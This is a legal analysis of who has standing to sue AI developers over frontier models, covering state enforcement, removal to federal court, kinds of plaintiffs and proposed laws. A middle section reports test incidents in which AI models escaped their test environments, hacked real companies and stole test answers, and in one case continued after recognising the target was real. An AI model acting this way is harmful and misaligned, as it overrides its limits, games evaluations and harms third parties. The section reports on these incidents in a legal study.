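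An attorney general can enforce a state statute without showing a personal injury because the legislature has assigned the office that job, just as a prosecutor can charge a robbery without having been its victim. Even federal courts recognize, under *Snapp*, that a state has a sovereign interest in enforcing its own laws. Massachusetts had to show an injury, its eroding coastline, in *Massachusetts v. EPA* because it was trying to make a federal agency regulate someone else.

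California's UCL draws the same distinction. The attorney general and local prosecutors can sue without showing lost money or property, because Proposition 64 changed the rule only for private plaintiffs. When the government seeks a temporary order and shows that it will probably prove a violation of a law that provides for injunctions, California courts also presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would do it serious damage, as a freeze on new models surely would.

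The states still have to prove that OpenAI broke the law, and their claims seem to support some court orders better than others. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, a judge could order it to correct its advertising, add protections for children and pay penalties. An order about future models is harder to connect to that violation. Florida would have to show that OpenAI's next models are likely to harm consumers in the same way unless someone outside the company checks them first. This is plausible for a new version of ChatGPT, but much less so for a research model the company never sells.

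The eight states' evidence gives even less support to their proposed ban on self-improving models. A chatbot can encourage a teenager to hurt himself without being able to improve itself, and a model that designs better models may never talk to a teenager. The words "aligned with human values" would also be difficult to enforce, because people disagree about what those values are and researchers have no agreed way to show that a model follows them.

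A state's power also has geographic limits. A state can protect its own consumers, but OpenAI could argue that a judge in Florida or Idaho has no authority over what its researchers do in California. The states would reply that they are regulating a company that sells to their residents. That reply supports conditions on selling a new model in Florida better than a ban on training one in another state.

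These cases may settle, and a settlement could go further than a court would. Several of the states' claims resemble those that Meta settled in August, according to Bernard and Hendrix. OpenAI could agree to outside safety reviews of its new models even if no consumer protection statute would let a judge require them. But each attorney general decides what to ask for and when to stop, and a resident who thinks the settlement is too weak usually cannot continue the case.

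### If the companies move the case to federal court

A defendant can usually move, or "remove", a case from state to federal court if the plaintiff could have filed it in federal court. The defendant normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to do so. No removal of the nonprofits' suit appears to have been reported by early December.

To move the case to federal court, the companies would first need a basis for federal jurisdiction. One basis is that the case arises under federal law, but the nonprofits are suing under a California statute, and a federal defense such as the First Amendment does not count. The companies might be able to argue this basis if the nonprofits rely on a federal statute, such as the one on computer hacking, to show that a practice is unlawful. The other common basis is that the two sides come from different states. That won't help once the nonprofits have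 served the California companies, because a defendant generally cannot remove a case on this basis in its home state. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California.

OpenAI would find it just as hard to remove the attorneys general's suits to federal court on this basis, because a state is not a citizen of any state.

Even if the companies found a basis for removing the case to federal court, it could stay there only if the nonprofits had Article III standing. The party seeking federal jurisdiction must show standing, so the companies would have to argue that the nonprofits had been injured. The nonprofits could then argue that they lack standing for the reasons the Supreme Court gave in rejecting the mifepristone doctors' suit, and ask to return to state court in San Francisco.

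A parking company made this mistake in *Collier v. SP Plus* (2018), another suit over credit card receipts. Two customers sued in an Illinois court because their receipts showed their cards' expiration dates. The company moved the case to federal court, then asked the judge to dismiss it because the customers had no injury. The judge did so, but a federal appeals court ruled that he should have sent the case back. Under the removal statute, a federal court that lacks jurisdiction over a removed case "shall" return it. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in San Francisco, had applied the same rule in 2016.

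A strict federal standing rule can therefore leave a defendant unable to move a case from state court to federal court. Justice Thomas made this point in his *TransUnion* dissent, warning that the company's success might be a "pyrrhic victory" because state courts would become the only forum for such claims.

Removal can still help a defendant because it takes time. In 2017 San Mateo County and other California communities sued oil companies in state court over rising seas. The companies removed the cases, and the argument over which court should hear them lasted until 2023. A similar delay would seriously hurt the nonprofits, who want to freeze AI at the level it had reached on November 12, 2026. In that time, the AI companies could release several more generations of models. A judge who then granted the order as written would have to take away systems people already used, which is much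 harder to justify than stopping a company from building them.

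## Who could sue over a frontier AI decision

A lawsuit over frontier AI could target a company that trains or releases a model, or a federal agency that approves one, buys one or declines to regulate it. Standing is easiest for people and businesses that have already lost something. A person who fears a catastrophe may have more at stake than any of them, but her case is the hardest to prove. In a suit against a company, the likely plaintiffs compare as follows:

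| Plaintiff | Injury | Weakest point | Relief available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization that an AI agent has hacked | Stolen data and repair costs | For an injunction, showing that it will probably happen again | Damages |
| Firm paying for new defenses | The money spent | Causation, since it needs protection from other attackers anyway | Little, unless a statute covers the expense |
| Neighbor of a data center | Dirty air or noise | Redressability, if she wants to stop the model | Limits on pollution, and penalties |
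| Worker replaced by AI | Lost wages | Causation, and the lack of a claim against the developer | Sometimes back pay from the employer |
| User | Lost money or exposed data | Showing what the system did | Damages, or a change to the product |
| State | Its own losses, or harm to residents | Connecting past harm to future models | Penalties, and conditions on sales |
| Group denied information | Not having the information | Finding a law that entitles the group to it | Disclosure |
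| Person who fears a catastrophe | A higher risk of death | Proof, imminence and other people's choices | An injunction, if she gets that far |

### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals and cut the test environment off from the internet, except for a tool that fetched software packages. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that tool, got online and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They broke into its systems and took the answers. They also entered four accounts on other services.

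Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the damage but gives no dollar figure. The intruder accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, brought in outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose models were responsible.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. Anthropic had searched 141,006 of its test runs for such behavior.

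- One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data, and it continued even after its written reasoning identified the company as real.
- Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
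- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the attacks. Meta also reported that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

All these victims could probably show standing to seek damages, because the harm has already happened and did not depend on a decision by a criminal or other third party. Their customers might also sue if the models reached the customers' data, but under *TransUnion* they would need to show more than a risk that someone might misuse it.

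The victims would also need a cause of action. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a person sue over certain kinds of hacking, usually if the losses reach $5,000 within a year. But the act requires intentional access. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue* that no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system does the hacking. They think a company may be reckless if it disables a model's safeguards while leaving a connection to outside networks.

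That argument is incomplete because the provision it relies on requires intentional access as well as reckless damage. OpenAI meant its models to hack something, but apparently not Hugging Face. The act also bars claims for negligently designed software.

Negligence law may suit the victims better, since it requires only that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm. Each new incident makes later ones easier to foresee. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes a software company's lawyer who compared the developers to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. California's Assembly Bill 316 also stops defendants from escaping liability by blaming the AI system.

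Hugging Face may never test any of this in court. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company would not take legal action for the time being, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

### Why a past attack may not justify an injunction

A hacked company that wants a court to restrict future tests has to show it will probably be a victim again. The rule comes from *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983). Adolph Lyons said police had stopped him over a broken taillight and choked him unconscious, though he had not resisted. He sued for damages and for an order limiting chokeholds.

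The Supreme Court held, five to four, that Lyons had no standing to seek the injunction. Justice Byron White wrote that the attack supported a claim for damages but did not show that the police would choke Lyons again. To get an injunction, Lyons would have had to show that he was likely to encounter the police again, and that officers either choked everyone they met or had the city's permission to act as they had toward him.

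Dissenting in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons*, Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that if plaintiffs had to show they would be choked in the future, nobody could get an injunction against police chokeholds, because nobody can know that. At least 16 people had died after Los Angeles police used chokeholds on them.

Hugging Face has a better argument than Lyons did. OpenAI's models attacked it because it seemed to hold the answers to a test, and it will presumably keep hosting such material. OpenAI expects such incidents to become "more commonplace", and its agents escaped a test environment again in September, according to Fortune (2026).

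Anthropic's victims would have more difficulty showing that they are likely to be harmed again. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and the next such run would probably hit somebody else. The company that shared its name with a fictional target could ask Anthropic to rename the target, which would remove the reason for that attack.

The timing of a suit also matters. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, and that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A company that sought an injunction after this change would have to show that the danger remained. If it had sought one before the change and had standing then, a judge could dismiss the request as moot only if Anthropic showed that the behavior was not reasonably likely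 to recur.

### Firms that pay for new defenses

Under *Monsanto*, a company's spending on security before any attack can be an injury if it responds to a substantial risk. The July incidents make that risk easier to prove, but they do not establish that any one developer caused the expense. A bank also needs protection from criminals, foreign governments and other developers' models, so it would probably buy much the same defenses even if OpenAI stopped testing.

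The bank would have a stronger case for standing if it could identify a cost caused by one product. Suppose a developer released an agent that could defeat a particular type of login, and the bank had to replace that login within weeks. The dates, the invoices and the agent's known abilities would connect the expense to the release.

Even then, the bank might have standing but no valid claim. Negligence law often denies compensation for purely financial losses. In 2019, for example, California's supreme court ruled against businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles but had suffered no injury or property damage. A hacked company can avoid this problem more easily if the attack damaged its own systems.

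### Data-center neighbors

People who live near a data center can base standing on ordinary pollution, much as Duke Power's neighbors relied on the warming of lakes. xAI, now part of SpaceX, used gas turbines to help power its Colossus data center in South Memphis. In June 2025 the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) gave notice that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act, alleging that xAI had installed as many as 35 turbines without the required permits. The county health department approved a permit for 15 turbines the next month.

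The Clean Air Act lets private people sue polluters, but they still need an injury to have standing. Neighbors who breathe a polluter's exhaust have one, and they may not have to prove that the exhaust made them ill. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court found standing for people who had stopped using a South Carolina river because they were reasonably worried about a company's illegal discharges. It also held that penalties paid to the government could help the plaintiffs by deterring further violations.

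A successful suit could shut down the turbines or force the company to cut their emissions, which might delay a training run, though the company could train the model somewhere else. The suit would not give the neighbors control over the model. *Duke Power* lets a plaintiff with a local injury make a broader legal argument, but she needs a law that supports it, and the Clean Air Act regulates the turbines' emissions, not the model.

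### Workers and users

Losing a job is a concrete injury, but an employer's decision usually comes between the release of a model and the dismissal. A worker could support causation with a memo in which the company said it was replacing her department with a named AI product. She would still have trouble finding a claim against the developer, because selling a product that does someone's job more cheaply is generally lawful. She may have a claim against her employer, because federal law requires many large employers to give 60 days' notice before a mass layoff, and workers who do not get it can seek back pay.

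Workers have a better chance of establishing standing against an agency that allows new competitors for their jobs. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit found that a union of technology workers had standing to challenge a program that let foreign graduates work in the United States, because the program increased competition for its members' jobs. If an agency allowed AI systems to do work that the law had reserved for licensed professionals, those professionals could make a similar argument.

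A user has a direct relationship with the company, which helps her establish standing if she paid for something she did not get or if the product harmed her. But her injury limits what she can ask for. A parent whose child received dangerous advice from a chatbot might get damages and changes to the chatbot, but that injury would not give her standing to seek an order stopping the company from training a separate model for scientific research.

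### When an agency makes the decision

An agency's approval gives an opponent a government decision to challenge, but the opponent must still show an injury. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a framework for federal vetting of the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own*). An opponent challenging the result would have to show that the agency's decision had legal consequences and was not just advice. An executive order also does not normally create a private right to sue.

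Hugging Face would have difficulty preventing another attack by challenging this pre-release vetting. OpenAI's models broke in during an internal test, and one was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Stricter vetting would not necessarily have stopped the test. Hugging Face would need to challenge an agency's decision about testing, if there was one.

If the law required an agency to study a model's dangers before acting, footnote 7 of *Lujan* would make it easier for someone whose own interests were threatened to sue. NEPA is unlikely to require that study for the model itself. Under the Three Mile Island decision, NEPA covers effects closely connected to a change in the physical environment. A new power plant for a data center fits that description much better than a software release does.

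A losing bidder can challenge an agency's purchase of an AI system more easily than anyone else, because it can show that it might have won the contract. A taxpayer who thinks the system is unsafe usually cannot sue. But if an agency used the system to cut off her disability benefits, she could challenge that decision in her own case.

Decisions not to regulate are harder to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to review the FDA's decision not to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, because it presumed that agencies have discretion over when to enforce the law. An opponent can sometimes get around this by petitioning for a new rule and challenging the refusal, as Massachusetts did. She would need a statute that gives an agency power over frontier models and evidence that a rule would reduce the danger to her. A state could rely on its own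 losses, such as the cost of restoring government computers after an attack.

People who cannot challenge the agency's decision may still be able to get its records. Anyone can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, and a refusal gives the requester standing to sue. The agency could still withhold trade secrets or classified information, and the records of a frontier model's safety test could easily contain both.

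### Businesses that want less regulation or faster AI

A developer can usually challenge a rule that delays its own model. Other businesses may also have standing if the rule predictably reduces their sales.

The Supreme Court accepted that kind of indirect injury in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025). California had required carmakers to reduce their fleets' emissions and sell more electric vehicles. Fuel producers challenged the EPA's approval of the rules. The government's side argued that striking down the rules might not help the producers, since carmakers might sell just as many electric cars anyway.

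Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for seven justices, thought it obvious that rules designed to reduce the use of liquid fuel would hurt the companies that sell it. Those companies did not need sworn statements from carmakers about what they would do. He asked, in effect, why California and the EPA were defending the rules if the rules made no difference.

By the same reasoning, a chipmaker could probably challenge a limit on training large models, because developers would buy fewer chips. People who want stricter rules can also cite the case when a company's response is easy to predict. But deaths from a weak safety rule are much harder to predict than lost sales from a sales ban.

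Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in dissent that the decision supports a perception that "moneyed interests enjoy an easier road to relief". Her criticism seems to describe the results fairly, even if the fuel producers were injured. A small financial loss is enough for standing, and businesses often have records that prove one.

Customers have used the same advantage in a case about slowing AI down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a suit that four paying subscribers, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide, filed in federal court in California on September 18, 2026. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow their work, and that the slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable.

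The alleged agreement was largely public. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on a slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies responded favorably the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees at several labs described competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs object only to an agreement among rivals, not to a company slowing its own work.

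The subscribers have a concrete interest because they paid for the products, and antitrust law lets private plaintiffs sue, including for injunctions against threatened losses. The weakest part of their case is whether the slowdown will cause them any loss. They sued six days after the essay, so they had little time to show that a subscription had become worse. They would have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, that the agreement delayed or weakened the companies' products, and that subscribers overpaid as a result.

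A subscriber's suit over an AI slowdown requires fewer predictions than a suit over human extinction. A court could hear her claim that the slowdown made her $20 subscription less useful, then dismiss her neighbor's claim that faster development might kill him, because his loss, though far greater, would be much harder to prove.

### A worked example: a small chance of a very large disaster

Suppose the release of a model adds a probability *p* of an event that kills a fraction *f* of the population. If everyone is equally exposed, each person's added risk of death is:

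*p* × *f*

The figures below are invented to compare this risk with the one in the methyl bromide case, where the EPA estimated a person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer at 1 in 129,000.

| Added chance of the event (*p*) | Fraction killed (*f*) | Each person's added risk | Compared with 1 in 129,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | About 13 times as high |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | About 13 times as high |
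| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | About 1.3 times as high |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1 million | About one-eighth as high |

A one-in-10,000 chance of killing a tenth of the population is a larger risk to each person than the risk in the methyl bromide case, and the harm is death rather than a treatable cancer. The plaintiff therefore should not lose because the individual risk is too small.

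But the two risks differ in a large group, because the cancers would occur more or less independently, while the AI deaths would all come from one event. In the methyl bromide case, at least one of NRDC's 490,274 members was very likely to develop cancer. With the numbers in the first row of the table, the expected number of AI deaths among those members would be 49, but there would be a 999 in 1,000 chance that the event never happened and so killed none of them.

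Judged only by expected deaths, the AI risk would be more serious. But a judge who wants a substantial risk "that the harm will occur", as Justice Alito put it in *Clapper*, might reject a one-in-1,000 chance however severe the harm. Justice Stevens wrote in *Massachusetts* that a more drastic harm needs a smaller increase in probability, which supports the plaintiff, but no Supreme Court decision has based standing on a risk like this alone.

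The plaintiff must also prove *p*. In the methyl bromide case, both sides used a model of how ozone loss leads to cancer, and doctors had long records of the disease. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. An expert could examine the AI model's abilities, safeguards and past failures, but her estimate of *p* would still rest heavily on judgment.

*p* is only the risk that this release adds. If a rival will soon offer something similar, the chance of the event might be 1 in 1,000 with the release and 1 in 1,100 without it, a difference of 1 in 11,000. If the event would kill 10% of people, each person's added risk falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 110,000. That is still slightly above the methyl bromide figure, but a small error in the assumption about the rival could eliminate that margin.

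*p* may also depend on other people's choices. If the plaintiff fears that terrorists will misuse the model, a court will want evidence that they would try, that the model would help them and that existing safeguards would fail. She would not have to prove all of this if she feared an attack by the developer's own agents, like the one in July.

Imminence depends on whether the court counts the exposure or the disaster as the injury. People might face the added risk from the day of release even if the disaster would come years later, much as ozone loss begins well before anyone gets cancer. But in the tire case, Kavanaugh rejected increased risk as an injury in itself, and a judge who followed him would ask when the disaster was likely to happen.

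### Can developers' warnings prove the danger?

The nonprofits' suit against five AI developers relies on concerns that the companies' own leaders have voiced, according to the Vietnamese outlet Tuoi Tre News (2026). Courts generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements against it, so the hearsay rule should not exclude these warnings, though how much they prove is a harder question.

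A safety report about one model is stronger evidence than an executive's estimate of the danger from AI in general, especially if the report describes a failed test and the conditions of the failure. The July incident reports are stronger still because they describe actual harm. They can show that a danger was foreseeable, but not, by themselves, that a much larger disaster is likely.

Detailed reports can also help the company. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behavior in its three incidents. That claim supports the case for stricter controls on testing but weakens the case against release. A plaintiff challenging a release would have to show that people could get around the safeguards or that the company might remove them.

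Warnings may matter most at the start of a case. They can make an allegation plausible enough to survive a motion to dismiss. The plaintiff can then demand internal documents and question employees under oath, but by summary judgment she needs evidence about a particular model.

If candid warnings make a company easier to sue, its lawyers will want vaguer ones. Evidence law addresses a similar problem with repairs by usually barring plaintiffs from using a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the defendant had been negligent before it. No equivalent rule protects a company's general warnings about AI. Mandatory reporting would reduce the temptation to say less if the law specified what a report must contain.

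### Existing AI laws mostly leave enforcement to the state

Only the attorney general can enforce the main safety duties in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, by seeking penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law lets employees sue over retaliation for reporting certain dangers, but it does not let people at risk from a model sue its developer for ignoring its safety plan. Developers report serious incidents to a state office, and the law exempts those reports from public records requests. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on the state for enforcement.

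Lawmakers have been more willing to authorize private suits over harm to users. Another California law from 2025 regulates companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship. A person who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation can seek an injunction and at least $1,000 per violation. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would let people sue over harm from defective AI systems. Both measures help an injured user much more than someone who fears harm from a future model.

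### What a new law could add

Congress could let people at risk sue to enforce a specific safety duty, such as testing a model before release. To follow Kennedy's advice in *Lujan*, it should say what harm the test is meant to prevent and who is exposed to it. It would do better to give the right to sue to companies whose computers a new hacking agent could plausibly attack than to "any person". Congress cannot remove the injury requirement in federal court, but with a procedural right, those companies would not have to prove what the test would find.

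A disclosure right could give more people standing. Delangue called for mandatory disclosure of cyberattacks by AI agents in a CBS interview, *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026). He also wanted people to be able to see what engineers had asked an agent to do and what steps it took. If Congress required this, a security firm that needed the information to protect its customers would have a good argument for standing under *Akins*. The firm could get the records without proving that another attack was coming, but it could not use that right to stop the next test.

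Congress could also offer a bounty to plaintiffs who win, but the bounty alone would not give them standing. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), a former employee accused a state agency of overcharging the federal government. The False Claims Act let him sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. Justice Antonin Scalia found that he had standing because Congress had in effect assigned him part of the government's own claim. He still lost because the act did not allow such a suit against a state.

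An AI bounty would therefore have to rest on a claim that belonged to the government, perhaps for penalties when a developer violates a federal safety law. The person suing would not need to show that the violation endangered her. A statute that solved the injury problem this way might still fail under Article II. Scalia left open whether these suits interfere with the President's power to enforce the law, and in 2023 three justices expressed interest in that question.

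A state can go further because its courts do not have to follow Article III. Illinois gives people a right to sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without the required consent. In 2019 its supreme court let a mother sue an amusement park for taking her son's fingerprint, although she had not shown any other harm. A state could give its residents a similar right to enforce AI testing or disclosure rules.

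### The case against more private suits

The Illinois law also shows the risk of very large liability. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that a company could violate the law every time an employee scanned her fingerprint. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. The legislature then limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company.

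Bounties can attract people with no interest in safety. Federal law once let anyone sue a company for falsely marking a product as patented and keep half the penalty. In 2010 an appeals court let a patent lawyer sue Brooks Brothers over bow ties marked with patents that had expired in the 1950s. Many similar suits followed, and Congress ended the bounty in 2011.

An AI law could produce the same kind of suit over a missing line in a safety report. Different judges might also order a developer to follow incompatible testing rules, and a competitor could bring a safety claim to delay a rival's product. An attorney general, by contrast, can set priorities, use public powers to investigate, and answer to voters for the result.

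These are good reasons not to let everyone sue for a large payment over every violation, but weaker reasons to deny people a right to get a required safety report or to bar a suit by a company that a model has already hacked. An attorney general may lack the staff or the political will to bring those cases. A legislature could require notice to the state before a private suit, as the Clean Air Act does, and let courts order compliance without awarding a fixed sum to each plaintiff. That would reduce the incentive for trivial suits and still let the people most directly affected act when the state does not.
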